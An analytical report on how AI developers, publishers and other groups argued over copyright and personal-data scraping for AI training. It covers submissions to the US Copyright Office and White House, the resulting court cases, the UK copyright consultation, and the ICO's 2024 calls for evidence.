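Anthropic and Microsoft put most of the responsibility on users when a model's answers contain copies of copyrighted works. Anthropic wrote that the person who enters the prompt will usually be the direct infringer, although courts could sometimes hold the service liable too. Microsoft compared AI tools to photocopiers. It had promised to defend its commercial customers if anyone sued them over the output, provided they had left the built-in safeguards on. The publishers said memorisation is inherent in these models and that developers must design against it.

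Two later cases have tested the claim that users cause the copying. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and presented long passages of its articles that ChatGPT had reproduced almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used abnormal prompts to get them. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and returned them in response to simple prompts. It held OpenAI responsible, not the users. The ruling applied German law, but its factual finding about the prompts counts against the photocopier comparison.

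### The same request to the White House

In early 2025, OpenAI and Google responded to the White House's request for views on its AI Action Plan. The White House could do more for them than the Copyright Office, which only advises on the law, because it sets trade policy and can propose legislation. Google asked to use publicly available data without "unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations", according to channel9's *Google joins OpenAI in pushing feds to codify AI training*. OpenAI presented fair use as a matter of national security, arguing that the United States would effectively lose the AI race if Chinese developers could use any data and American developers could not.

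The warning about China had precedents in 2023, when a16z told the Copyright Office that overzealous enforcement could cost the US "the battle for global AI dominance" and Anthropic said that conflicting national rules might push development overseas. In 2025 OpenAI made competition with China its main argument, but the request hardly changed. OpenAI and Google still wanted to train on public material without a licence. Google said this would not significantly affect rights holders, much as Microsoft had said that training did not reduce the value of a work.

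The new emphasis also relied on the claim that Chinese labs do not have to pay for copyrighted data. China's 2023 rules on generative AI tell developers to respect intellectual property when they train models, though officials may not enforce this strictly. Even if Chinese labs pay nothing, the size of their advantage depends on what licences would cost American labs, so the national security argument depends on the same disputed number as the economic one.

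The Action Plan, published in July 2025, made no recommendation on copyright. President Trump said at its launch that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book a model learned from.

By that autumn rights holders were talking about competition too. Copyright Alliance (2025) wrote that its members wanted both the AI and creative industries to "continue to dominate globally", and that weak licensing would hold AI back by forcing models to learn from more and more synthetic data. Authors Guild (2025), answering a later White House request, contrasted Anthropic's $183 billion valuation with the median $20,000 a year that full-time writers earn from writing. The comparison suggests that labs could afford to pay something, but it doesn't show how much AI has cost writers, whose incomes depend on many other things.

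### What the Copyright Office concluded

In May 2025 the Office published the part of its report that deals with training. It found that copying works into a training dataset infringes copyright unless a defence such as fair use applies, and that a model's weights can be infringing copies if the model has memorised protected text. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, depending on the works, where the lab got them and what the model was for.

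The Office accepted several of the labs' arguments. It agreed that training a general model on a large, varied dataset will often be transformative. Using whole works would generally count against a lab, but Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues* notes that the Office thought doing so might be necessary for some kinds of training, and therefore reasonable if the purpose was transformative. Safeguards that stop a model from reproducing its training text would also help a lab's case. The Office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now, so it did not propose the statutory licence that a16z had called unworkable.

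The US Copyright Office sided with rights holders on most other questions. It rejected the idea that training is inherently non-expressive and did not accept that a model learns as a person does. It accepted that a flood of generated books or songs could harm the market for human ones, even if no generated work copied a particular human one. It also said that lost licensing fees would count against fair use if licences were available or likely to be feasible. The Office thought an opt-out was inconsistent with the principle that copyright owners must consent first. Its firmest conclusion was that using vast numbers of works commercially to produce competing material goes beyond established fair use, especially when a lab has obtained the works illegally.

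The Office issued the report as a "pre-publication version", saying it expected to make no substantive changes. The report still has that status. The day after it appeared, President Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office. She sued, and in September 2025 an appeals court let her stay in the post during the case. The report does not bind courts, although judges may find its reasoning persuasive.

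### How the factual claims have held up

Within seven weeks of the report, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on training with books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that the training was fair use and highly transformative. He rejected the market harm argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would lead to an explosion of competing works. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria criticised that comparison. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many cases because generated books could flood the market. Meta still won because the authors had offered almost no evidence of this harm.

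Both judges therefore accepted much of what the labs had said about training. Thomson Reuters had won its case earlier that year, but the start-up's tool did not generate text.

The *Bartz* case also revealed that Anthropic's submission had not disclosed its collection of pirated books. Anthropic had told the Office that Claude's training data came from the public internet, commercially obtained datasets, users and contractors, and its own staff and systems, and that it conducted "legal and ethical diligence" on its data. Alsup found that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books in 2021 and 2022. A pirate library is on the public internet, so the description may have been literally accurate, but the Office could not have worked out from it that Anthropic held those books. Alsup ruled that keeping them in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5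 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books.

Meta had downloaded books from pirate libraries too. U.S. senators discussed both companies at a July 2025 hearing (*Senate Hearing 119-202*). The publishers had raised the problem in their December 2023 reply comments, which mentioned Books3, a collection of an estimated 183,000 pirated titles.

The prices that labs have paid since 2023 support Meta's claim of "incredibly small" royalties for some works and contradict it for others. In early 2024 Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its forums. They held roughly 17 billion posts and comments, so the price was about a third of a cent a year for each one, and the money goes to Reddit rather than to the users who wrote them. Later that year the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors a deal, reportedly with Microsoft, that paid $5,000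 a book for a three-year license. Author and publisher would split the payment equally, leaving the author $2,500.

These prices also make a16z's estimate look too high. Half a million books at $5,000 each would cost $2.5 billion for three years, or about $830 million a year. Five billion web posts at the Reddit price would add less than $20 million. Music, pictures, film and news would add to the total, as would tracing the owners of web pages, and owners might charge more if the law required every lab to buy licenses. But the total would still have to rise more than tenfold to reach the bottom of a16z's range.

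Pritt (2025), a lawyer for authors suing Meta, told the Senate that licensing was "already happening on a large scale" and that Meta itself paid for some material. The deals are weaker evidence about scraping than this suggests. In a June 2024 letter to the Copyright Office, OpenAI (2024) said that it did not enter partnerships solely for publicly available data. It paid for private archives and for the right to display long excerpts in its answers. A publisher's contract with OpenAI is therefore not an admission that OpenAI needs a licence to train on public pages.

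Licensing has worked best where a few companies own most of the works, as Sag argued. In late 2025 Universal Music settled with the AI music company Udio, and Warner Music settled with Udio and its competitor Suno. All three settlements included licences for new products. Books have been harder to license. According to the *Kadrey* ruling, Meta approached publishers about licences in 2023 and learned that individual authors often held the necessary rights. This supports the labs' complaint that owners are hard to find and pay, even when a work's author is known.

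a16z had also warned that the cost of copyright liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" the development of AI models. Chhabria called a similar suggestion ridiculous and said that if copyrighted works were as necessary as the companies claimed, they would find a way to pay for them. Anthropic's settlement came to less than 1% of the valuation that the Authors Guild cited, and the company has gone on releasing new models. But it was a single payment for past copying, and a small developer with the same liability would have gone bankrupt.

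No court has yet settled how much AI-generated work reduces sales of human work. The *Kadrey* decision applied only to the thirteen authors who sued, so other authors can bring the same claim against Meta with the sales evidence that the thirteen lacked.

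## What did firms tell the UK government about copyright and AI training?

The labs that defended fair use in Washington could not rely on it in the UK. The UK's data mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a lab generally needs licences to train a commercial model there. The UK government thought this might be holding AI back, and in December 2024 it asked the public to choose between four options.

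Option 0 would leave the law as it was. Option 1 would require a licence for training in every case, make labs disclose their data, and require models offered in Britain to meet UK copyright rules even if they were trained abroad. Option 2 would create a broad data mining exception, with no right for copyright owners to object. Option 3, which the government said it preferred, would create an exception with an opt-out, as in the EU. A lab could copy anything it had lawful access to, such as an open web page or a journal it subscribed to, unless the owner had objected in a form that software can read. Labs would also have to disclose more about their training data.

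| Option | Online responses | All responses, including emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No change | 7% | 10% |
| 1: Licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2: Broad exception | 0.5% | Very low |
| 3: Exception with opt-out | 3% | 3% |

### How officials counted the answers

*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December progress statement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers only the 10,112 people and organisations that used the online survey. About 1,400 others responded by email, which had no tick-box for their preferred option. For the March 2026 report, officials added the preferences they could find in the emails to the survey results, and support for no change rose from 7% to 10%.

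If the March percentages are shares of all 11,520 responses, around 450 emails preferred no change and about as many preferred licences in all cases (option 1), so people who emailed were much more evenly divided than people who used the survey. The difference probably matters less than it appears, because many supporters of option 1 liked existing copyright law and wanted disclosure rules and better enforcement. An official could reasonably have counted an email saying so under either option. Together the two options had 95% of online responses and 91% of all responses.

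The government had promised that a person would read and analyse every response without using AI. The Intellectual Property Office, which is responsible for UK copyright policy, gave the work to about eighty of its officials and analysts. For each question, they recorded the themes a respondent raised, whether the overall view was positive or negative, and any detailed proposals. They then checked that different readers interpreted responses the same way. The coding showed which opinions went together. For example, respondents who wanted licensing often also wanted labs to disclose their data.

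According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, most creative industry respondents wanted licences to be required in all cases, while most technology respondents favoured a copyright exception for data mining, either with an opt-out for rights holders (option 3) or without one (option 2). More than 3,000 responses copied or adapted a campaign's template, and officials counted each one separately, so the consultation's percentages partly reflect how many people each side persuaded to write in.

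### Why OpenAI and Google asked for different things

The full OpenAI and Google submissions are public. For most other firms, the March 2026 report quotes only the passages that officials selected.

OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) argues for option 2, mainly by claiming that companies invest where the law is clear. OpenAI had recently announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States, and it said that exceptions such as fair use had made this possible. US law was less settled than this implied. Two weeks before OpenAI responded, a US trial court had rejected fair use in the Thomson Reuters case, and OpenAI was a defendant in other suits. OpenAI also told the government that energy costs and planning rules for data centres affect where companies build, so a new copyright exception might not have been enough to attract them.

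OpenAI objected to option 3 because it expected too many owners to opt out. If owners could object easily and collectively, it argued, most copyrighted material would become unavailable, and only "the wealthiest and already data-rich technology companies" could train advanced models. Everyone else would be in roughly the same position as under existing law, with extra compliance costs. OpenAI also said that nobody could remove the effect of a particular work from a trained model, so objections should apply only to future training. Even then, its lawyers would have to check for new objections before each training run.

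OpenAI was willing to accept conditions on option 2. Developers would have to use lawfully obtained copies, use them only for training, and take reasonable steps to stop their models from reproducing protected work. The requirement for lawful copies would have ruled out the pirate libraries that Anthropic and Meta had used.

Google agreed that option 2 would make the UK most competitive, but it recommended an amended option 3 with an opt-out for owners, lighter disclosure rules and a new exception for commercial research. It also wrote that "training on the open web must be free", since in its view owners who did not opt out had no right to payment. Both labs therefore wanted to train without paying owners, but they differed over whether owners should be able to refuse.

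Google may have been more willing than OpenAI to accept refusals because it was getting fewer of them. It cited a 2024 study by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, which found that half of news sites blocked OpenAI's crawler and nearly a quarter blocked Google's. At those rates, OpenAI would lose about twice as many news sites as Google under an opt-out. Google also owns YouTube, which gives it a large supply of material that OpenAI lacks.

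OpenAI made a similar argument. It described itself as a medium-sized challenger, although investors had valued it at $157 billion the previous October, and warned that a licensing rule would favour the largest technology companies. It said these companies already held large stores of data and owned copyrights from their expansion into video games and television. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, fits that description.

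Google had also already built the kind of opt-out it was recommending. Since September 2023, website owners have been able to keep their pages out of training for Google's Gemini models by adding a setting called Google-Extended to their robots.txt files. Google asked that any official standard follow the same approach, which would have meant little new work for the company under option 3. Google-Extended does not affect a site's ranking in Google Search. Publishers are separately concerned about the AI-written summaries in search results, and by March 2026 the UK's competition regulator was consulting on whether to make Google explain how it uses their work in them.

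Google might have gained more from the research exception than it would have lost from the opt-out. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, and much of the laboratory's work might have qualified if the exception had come with a broad definition of research and no opt-out. Another possible explanation is that Google thought it easier to amend option 3, which the government had already said it preferred, than to replace it.

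Anthropic, which, like OpenAI, owns no large platform, also chose option 2. It said the exception would improve AI safety, reduce bias and foster competition. The three labs' choices fit the idea that owning a platform makes an opt-out easier to accept, but three companies are too few to rule out the other explanations.

OpenAI and Google also disagreed about what standards like robots.txt can block. OpenAI said that they apply to whole websites and cannot distinguish between files. Google said, correctly, that an owner can block a single web address, including the address of one image. But this doesn't help an illustrator whose picture appears on somebody else's site. The consultation paper had suggested that developers might have to avoid other copies of a work once its owner had objected to the use of one. Google replied that it was not the role of AI developers to police the internet.

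### What is one article worth?

Google's main argument against paying was the one Meta had made in Washington, that no single work matters much to a model. It cited a study from Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, that starts from Euler's theorem in economics. Under certain conditions, a firm can pay each input what the last unit of it adds to output, and the payments add up to the value of everything produced. According to the study, training data doesn't fit this rule, because people can reuse data without using it up and because doubling the data does not double what a model can do. If paid for what it adds, one article among billions would earn almost nothing. Google concluded that any price would be "a pure bargaining issue".

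The same is true of a song on a streaming service. Few subscribers would leave if one song disappeared, but the service still pays for music because record companies and collecting societies bargain over many songs at once. Google wrote that "it is the entirety of the dataset that makes it useful", which implies that someone who controlled a large part of it would have something worth paying for. Collective licensing would create such sellers, and both labs opposed it. OpenAI answered "No" when the government asked whether it should encourage collective licensing, and said that mandatory licences would slow development and restrict access to data. Google pointed out that collecting societies cannot license web pages whose owners nobody can identify, which is a serious problem for the open web but a much smaller one for recorded music.

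The government asked firms how much they paid for licences each year and how much disclosure would cost them. OpenAI left the licensing question blank and, for disclosure, referred to an earlier answer that contained no figure. It had already signed several deals with news organisations, so it could have reported prices unless its contracts kept them confidential.

Google put the benefits of AI to the UK at up to £400 billion by 2030, using a figure from a report on its own economic impact. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the impact assessment that accompanied the March report, uses estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to put the possible gain at £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030. The two figures may measure different things. Both cover AI adoption in general, so they don't show how much of the gain depends on copyright law.

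### What disclosure would lead to

OpenAI opposed detailed disclosure, telling the government that greater transparency would "intensify rights holders' demands for mass data licensing" and so harm AI in the UK. It also said that rights holders wanted the EU's disclosure rules mainly to strengthen their position in licensing talks and to start lawsuits. Rights holders agreed that knowing what labs had copied would help them charge for it or sue, but gave this as a reason for disclosure. Since both sides expected disclosure to lead to more licensing, the government had good reason to believe that it would.

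Google objected to disclosing information about training data because attackers could use it to target a model and it could reveal trade secrets. It added that developers often cannot tell who owns a web page, since nobody has to register copyright, and that the web changes too quickly for any summary to stay accurate. Google also said that courts can already order disclosure during a lawsuit. But an artist needs some reason to sue before a court can help. The UK government cites a survey by a collecting society for artists in which 22% said that AI developers had trained on their work and 63% were unsure.

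Over 90% of respondents to the online survey agreed that developers should disclose their sources, but they disagreed about how much detail to require. The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, wanted file names and the name of each publisher a lab had scraped. The Startup Coalition, which represents early-stage British technology companies, said that listing individual works would require manual checking that start-ups could not afford. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, said that proper documentation was not an undue burden with the right tools, and that its best-documented datasets were the most downloaded. The Startup Coalition's and Hugging Face's claims are compatible, because describing a dataset is much less work than listing everything in it.

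### Firms that own content and sell AI tools

RELX owns the journal publisher Elsevier and the legal database LexisNexis, and also sells AI tools for analysing data. It told the UK government that option 3, "with the right safeguards", could bridge the gap between rights holders and AI providers. It was much stricter on details that affected its own publications. It wanted developers to publish a list of the content they used, and it wanted guidance saying that anyone who trained a model under the non-commercial research exception would need licences before selling the model.

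An opt-out would have been a relatively small burden for RELX. Option 3 covered only works that a developer could lawfully access, and much of RELX's content is available only to subscribers, so the company could have set the price of data mining in its contracts. It also has staff who can add machine-readable objections to its websites. Its AI products could have used other people's material under the same exception.

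Adobe sells design software to professional artists and photographers, and runs a stock picture library and an image generator. It acknowledged that option 2 would be most attractive to AI developers but said it was important to address creators' concerns, and the government listed it among the supporters of option 3. Adobe had promoted its generator as safe for businesses because it was trained largely on licensed pictures. Option 1 would have raised its rivals' costs most, by making them pay for pictures too, but Adobe doesn't appear to have chosen it. It may have wanted to use the exception itself, or to avoid offending either its creative customers or its technology partners.

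The trade association techUK had to represent members who disagreed with one another. Some regarded option 3 as the "minimum bar necessary" to keep the UK competitive. The association said the opt-out needed work before it would function. Its smaller members reported trouble getting data at scale under existing law.

The Startup Coalition wanted option 2 and said that the other options would entrench the advantages of the "tech giants". UK copyright law affects start-ups that adapt existing models more than it affects American labs, because small British firms are less able to move the work abroad. But the government noted that these start-ups often need specialist data, such as medical records, that is not on the open web. An exception for lawfully accessible works wouldn't give them access to private archives.

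The Startup Coalition said that AI companies would train on British material whether or not its owners opted out, and that the UK would miss the economic benefit. This is plausible, since large labs told the government that they trained their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States. Their answers also suggest that a copyright exception would do little for labs that could already train elsewhere.

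### What rights holders said about the opt-out

UK Music, which represents the British music industry, objected to the principle of option 3. It said that "consent must be obtained, never assumed", and predicted that the industry would lose millions in potential licensing revenue. The Publishers Association cited a report that AI developers spend only 0.1% of their budgets on licensing, and argued that this spending could grow a great deal if owners could enforce their rights more easily. The figure suggests that labs could afford to pay more, but it doesn't show what it would cost to license everything they use.

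The Publishers Association also pointed to evidence that a model had reproduced passages of a Harry Potter novel word for word. Google had said that models contain no copies of their training data and that near-copies were exceedingly rare. It cited a study of image generators in which researchers made 175 million attempts and got 94 near-duplicates. They made 500 attempts for each of the 350,000 most frequently repeated images, so they extracted about one in every 3,700 images they tried. That is still rare, especially for images chosen because a model was likely to memorise them. But the study didn't test text, which is what the publishers were complaining about.

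The strongest practical complaints came on behalf of individuals and small firms. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella group for writers, illustrators, photographers and others, called opting out "significantly burdensome" for individuals and "impossible" for anyone with many works. It also said few licensing deals benefited individual creators. The Association of Independent Music reported that very few AI developers had approached independent record labels. The Independent Publishers' Guild was more positive, saying 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it.

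The Motion Picture Association, which had rejected both extremes in the US debate over fair use, supported stronger enforcement of existing law in Britain. It said an opt-out would put the burden on copyright owners, some of whom lacked the resources to protect themselves. Some other rights holders said they preferred American fair use to a European opt-out because they expected US courts to interpret fair use narrowly. OpenAI also held up US law as a model, but because it expected the courts to interpret fair use broadly.

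The Society of Authors, a writers' trade union, complained that the consultation's proposals had created uncertainty with "a direct adverse impact" on the market for licences. A lab that expected a copyright exception within a year or two would have had good reason to delay signing a contract, though the market for AI licences continued to grow after the consultation closed.

### Why the government dropped its preferred option

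Opponents of option 3 disagreed about how many works would remain available for training. Several labs expected so many owners to opt out that the exception would be useless. Many in the creative industries expected opting out to be so difficult that most works would remain available, making option 3 much the same as option 2. Both could have been partly right if large publishers opted out and freelancers failed to. The UK government said it could not tell how many works would remain available, which made it difficult to forecast the effects of its proposal.

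In March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred option 3, citing strong opposition, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in technology and foreign law. It also rejected option 2 for the time being because it posed the greatest risk to licensing income. It declined to apply UK copyright law to training abroad, as option 1 proposed, because some AI companies might withdraw their products from Britain in response.

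The impact assessment contains no monetary estimate of the costs or benefits of any option, and officials described this as proportionate while the evidence was changing so fast. They also knew of no frontier model in training at a UK data centre. OpenAI and Google had predicted that a copyright exception would bring investment, but the government was unsure whether reform would attract much.

Some of the evidence from rights holders was also weak. The assessment cites a report by the Independent Society of Musicians in which 99% of the creators surveyed said that AI companies had scraped their work without consent. This is hard to reconcile with the artists' survey, where most respondents did not know. The society may have reached people who already felt strongly about the issue, and some may have assumed that anything online had been scraped.

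The government left open one reform, a copyright exception for particular purposes such as scientific research. This was the most popular alternative that respondents proposed, and the government agreed to gather more evidence on it. An exception only for research could help a university or a drug company, but it would not let an AI lab train a general-purpose chatbot. It would offer labs much less than the commercial research exception that Google wanted, if Google's version covered general-purpose models.

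Little has changed in the law since then. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to Parliament with more than 10,000 signatures, Phelan asked for developers to be legally required to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. Ministers replied in August 2026 that they were still considering whether this was appropriate, as part of a review of how creators can control the use of their work online.

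By the autumn, members of Parliament were no longer sure which minister was in charge of the policy, because the government had reorganised its departments. In a letter of 13 October (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026), the committee chair Caroline Dinenage asked the minister for creative industries who was responsible and when the review would appear. She also asked when the government would start a consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's face or voice), which it had planned for that summer, and requested answers by 30 October.

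The Publishers Association argued that a company infringes copyright if it offers a model in the UK after training it abroad on protected British works. The courts may settle this question before ministers do. In November 2025 the High Court rejected a similar claim by Getty Images because there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion contained copies of Getty's pictures, but it accepted that a model containing such copies could be an infringing copy. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, though according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, the appeal ruling will not resolve every dispute over AI and copyright in Britain.

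## What did the ICO hear about scraping personal data?

The UK government's copyright consultation dealt mainly with the people who own web pages, but the ICO had already spent much of 2024 consulting on the people those pages describe. Its five calls for evidence covered the legal ground for training on scraped personal data, how specific a lab's purposes must be, how accurate training data and answers must be, what rights people have over data used in a model, and which company in the supply chain is responsible.

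In the first call, which closed on 1 March 2024, the ICO initially thought that legitimate interests could justify training on scraped data. It also believed that most training needed large-scale scraping, so a lab could expect to pass the necessity test without much argument.

### Who answered

The ICO (2024) received responses to its scraping call from 77 organisations and 16 members of the public, about twice as many as for its second call. That makes 93 respondents, but the ICO also counted 31 survey forms and 47 emails, which makes only 78. Eighteen respondents came from the creative industries, nine were law firms, eight were technology companies and eight were trade or membership bodies.

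The British Copyright Council (2024), whose members represent over 500,000 creators, told the ICO in *ICO consultation series on generative AI and data protection* that its role was important "in the absence of a dedicated regulator safeguarding the interests of creators". Many creative industry respondents argued that scraping infringes copyright and is therefore also unlawful under data protection law. The ICO agreed, but said it could not decide what counts as copyright infringement.

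Of the 31 respondents who used the survey form, 19 agreed with the ICO's initial analysis. That figure is not very informative, because most organisations replied by email, and respondents could have agreed either because the analysis allowed scraping or because it set conditions. The ICO summarised the arguments by sector without naming anyone, so outsiders can link an argument to an organisation only if that organisation published its submission.

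### One forum post and three tests

Suppose that in 2014 a woman used her real name on a parenting forum to ask how other families coped with epilepsy like her son's. Years later, an AI lab's crawler copies the thread. The post contains personal data about her and her son, who never posted anything.

To rely on legitimate interests, the lab must first state its purpose. Selling a chatbot could count, but the ICO wanted labs to be specific. Developers and some law firms cited commercial and social benefits, and several respondents argued that generative AI is good for society simply because it is innovative. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, argued in its *Written Evidence Submission on the Lawful Basis for Web Scraping* that building a model should be a sufficient purpose. It pointed out that search engines also copy the web without knowing what people will search for.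 The British Copyright Council objected that a lab copying creative works may have no clear purpose beyond building a generic model.

The ICO did not accept the comparison with search engines. The son could ask Google to stop showing the thread in searches for his name, but having it removed from a trained model would be much harder. The ICO said a lab may still give a general purpose, but it will then struggle more with the balancing test, and it must produce evidence of the benefits it claims.

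A lab that scrapes personal posts must show that it needs them. Developers told the ICO that they could not train models without scraped data because training requires so much data, and that varied data made models more accurate and less biased. The Center for Data Innovation added that synthetic data is no substitute, since the models that generate it must first train on real data. The Ethical Web Data Collection Initiative, a group of scraping companies, predicted in *Mindfully Training AI Models Using Public Data* (2024) that British models would be "inferior by design" if the law put all personal data off limits.

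Many creative industry respondents replied that labs could license datasets from publishers instead. The British Copyright Council said that scraping without consent fails the necessity test because a developer can always ask for permission. This argument is reasonable for a novelist with an agent, but a lab has no practical way to ask everyone who has posted on a parenting forum.

In their copyright arguments, Meta and Google had told governments that no single work matters much to a model. If so, a lab could leave out the epilepsy thread and lose almost nothing, so it is hard to argue that copying it was necessary. The best reply is probably that the lab needs a large volume of such posts and cannot check billions of them one by one. That reply depends on the cost of filtering, which a regulator could ask the lab to document.

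To pass the balancing test, the lab's interest has to outweigh those of the mother and son. Civil society groups and the creative industries thought it usually would not, because people who don't know about the copying cannot object to it. Developers answered that the benefits to society should count heavily. The Center for Data Innovation went further and argued that the availability of data on the open web should satisfy this test automatically. If someone had posted the data wrongly, it said, that person was to blame, so the son's complaint would be against his mother. The ICO replied that people may not expect a practice even if it is common, especially when a lab reuses information years after someone shared it for another purpose.

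The son's epilepsy raises another problem because health is "special category" data, which a lab may use only if it meets one of a short list of extra conditions. The ICO had not asked about this, but many respondents brought it up. Civil society groups and others struggled to see how a lab could meet any of those conditions when training a model. Developers often said that they collected personal data only incidentally. The ICO said that this made no difference, and that it was scrutinising how labs handled special category data.

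Lawyers disagreed about whether a lab could pass all three tests. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, said in its *Call for evidence response* that a lab could in principle, if it limited how people used the model. BILETA, an association of technology law academics, thought the ICO's analysis was generally good. Holman (2024) found generative AI incompatible with legitimate interests. Holman, a partner at the law firm Cripps, led a response with more than 20 contributors. The group called themselves "tech evangelists", and their strict reading of the law supported their request that the ICO update its rules, or Parliament change the law, so that AI could grow.

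### Why the ICO changed its view of necessity

In December 2024 the ICO kept legitimate interests as the only available legal ground for scraping personal data but no longer assumed that scraping was necessary. It had received evidence of other methods, such as publishers collecting personal data directly from people and licensing it transparently. Developers must now explain why they cannot use a different source. The law had always required them to show necessity, but the ICO's initial view had made this much easier.

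Lawyers at Slaughter and May also linked the firmer position to the submissions on alternatives in *ICO Gen AI consultation response*. The closest published match for the evidence the ICO described is from the ALPSP (2024), the trade association for not-for-profit scholarly publishers. The ALPSP disputed that "only extremely large data sets work" and cited a study in *Nature Communications* on the value of data quality over quantity. It also said many of its members were licensing limited content libraries for AI training.

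Those members would gain from the change, because a lab that has to justify not buying a licence is more likely to buy one. Other sellers of licensed data would benefit in the same way. Some respondents openly said they would benefit. One told the ICO that its approach "will benefit our organisation and other responsible developers of generative AI", which suggests that the respondent is a developer that already avoids unlicensed scraping. A creative industry respondent to a later call looked forward to "a more equal playing field" with AI-generated work.

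The scholarly publishers' central claim, that they were selling licences, was nonetheless sound. They were in a position to know, and a lab could have contradicted them if it were false. By then Getty and Adobe had also released image generators trained largely on licensed pictures. The labs had claimed that training could not happen without scraping, and these few counterexamples were enough to show that the claim was too broad.

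The counterexamples don't show that a lab could build a general-purpose chatbot entirely from licensed material. A library of journal articles might be enough for a model that answers chemistry questions, but it contains little of the everyday English found on a parenting forum. So whether scraping is necessary depends on the purpose the lab named in the first test. The ICO asked labs to explain themselves rather than declaring that licensing was enough, and the publishers' evidence could support little more than that.

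Licensing doesn't necessarily protect the people in the data either. *ICO Publishes Final Response to Consultation on Generative AI and Data Protection* notes that the Italian data protection authority had challenged the alternative the ICO suggested. In November 2024 the authority warned GEDI, which publishes *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, that giving OpenAI its archive could break data protection law, since newspaper archives hold sensitive details about millions of people. The parenting forum could sell its posts to a lab, as Reddit sold access to Google, and details of the son's epilepsy would still end up in the training data without anyone asking him. The condition that publishers be transparent about licensing data protects him more than the payment does.

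The ICO accepted the publishers' evidence but not the remedy many of them wanted. Creative industry respondents often suggested consent as the legal ground, and the ALPSP wanted others to use people's data and content only with explicit consent. The ICO answered that a lab has no direct relationship with the people whose data it scrapes, and that those people could not easily withdraw consent because removing their data might mean retraining the model.

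### What developers did not tell the ICO

Labs could have answered the publishers with figures for the cost of licensed data and for how much worse a model trained on it would be. The ICO had asked about costs and benefits. About 50 respondents to the scraping call answered, but only 10 gave any detail. Two ticked the box for the cost of buying access to proprietary datasets. One organisation suggested measuring the benefit of scraping by comparing the price of other ways to get data. That comparison would have been useful, but the ICO's summary contains no figures from it.

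The results for the whole series were no clearer. Thirty-five respondents expected both costs and benefits, 15 only benefits, nine only costs and 13 neither, while 16 were unsure. The ICO called the 35 a majority, although they made up 39%. It thought limits on scraped data would probably be a net cost for developers, but that the sample was too small to support conclusions about the market. None of its major changes came from this feedback.

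The ICO suggested that low engagement might mean firms had few concerns, but they may have preferred to discuss the matter privately. In reply to a June 2024 freedom of information request, the ICO confirmed that it had been in direct discussions with OpenAI, Google and Meta about the legal ground for training. It had written to OpenAI and Google in June 2023, seven months before the first call for evidence. Publishers had no opportunity to dispute what the labs told the ICO in those discussions.

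Respondents also suggested many technical safeguards, but apart from theories and prototypes, the ICO did not receive enough verifiable evidence to judge whether they worked. In *Taking full advantage of generative AI benefits*, techUK (2024) listed machine unlearning, which aims to make a model forget particular data without full retraining. techUK acknowledged that research was continuing, and according to the ICO's report, current techniques do not scale to large models.

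Respondents on every side agreed that transparency was important, but they meant different things by it. One civil society organisation proposed a public AI registry. techUK wanted companies to be able to give people a more general explanation when disclosing details might help competitors. The ICO said that many developers were not meeting even their basic legal duty to inform people whose data they had scraped, and told them to improve significantly. It also supported greater transparency from developers in its reply to the government's copyright consultation.

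### How France and the EU consulted

The French regulator, the CNIL, held a workshop with the ICO during the series. The CNIL consulted on its own draft guidance about legitimate interests and scraping in mid-2024 and published final versions in June 2025. In September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, for an opinion on AI models. The EDPB held one online event for interested parties in November and adopted the opinion in December. The CNIL and the EDPB, like the ICO, accepted that legitimate interests could be a valid ground if a lab passed the three tests.

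The EDPB consulted more fully on scraping in 2026, when it adopted draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) on 7 July and invited public comment. The draft suggests ways for labs to limit what they collect, such as considering synthetic data first, filtering out certain kinds of data and skipping websites that clearly oppose scraping. These steps might have kept a lab from copying the epilepsy thread.

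The CNIL and the EDPB asked for comments on detailed draft guidance. The ICO published a short provisional analysis and said which fact it was unsure about, and this probably made it easier for publishers to send evidence on that point.

### What the ICO has done since

The ICO's position on scraping had seemingly not changed by May 2026, according to the law firm EM Law (2026). Labs still had to justify why alternatives would not work. Privacy Laws & Business reported in *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* that the ICO had announced on 8 October that ten leading developers had changed, or promised to change, their data protection practices. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap* (2026), the ICO also set out what it expects of developers on topics including transparency, legal grounds and people's rights. Jameson found that British and EU guidance broadly agreed but differed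 on documentation and special category data.

At the same time, the ICO opened another call for evidence on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

John Edwards, Information Commissioner during the 2024 series, resigned in June 2026, and a commission with a board is replacing the single commissioner, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains in *The ICO at a turning point*. Regulations made in 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to GDPRLocal's *ICO Artificial Intelligence Data Protection Rules & Enforcement*. The code had apparently not been published by November, when Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* included an article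 on what to expect from it.

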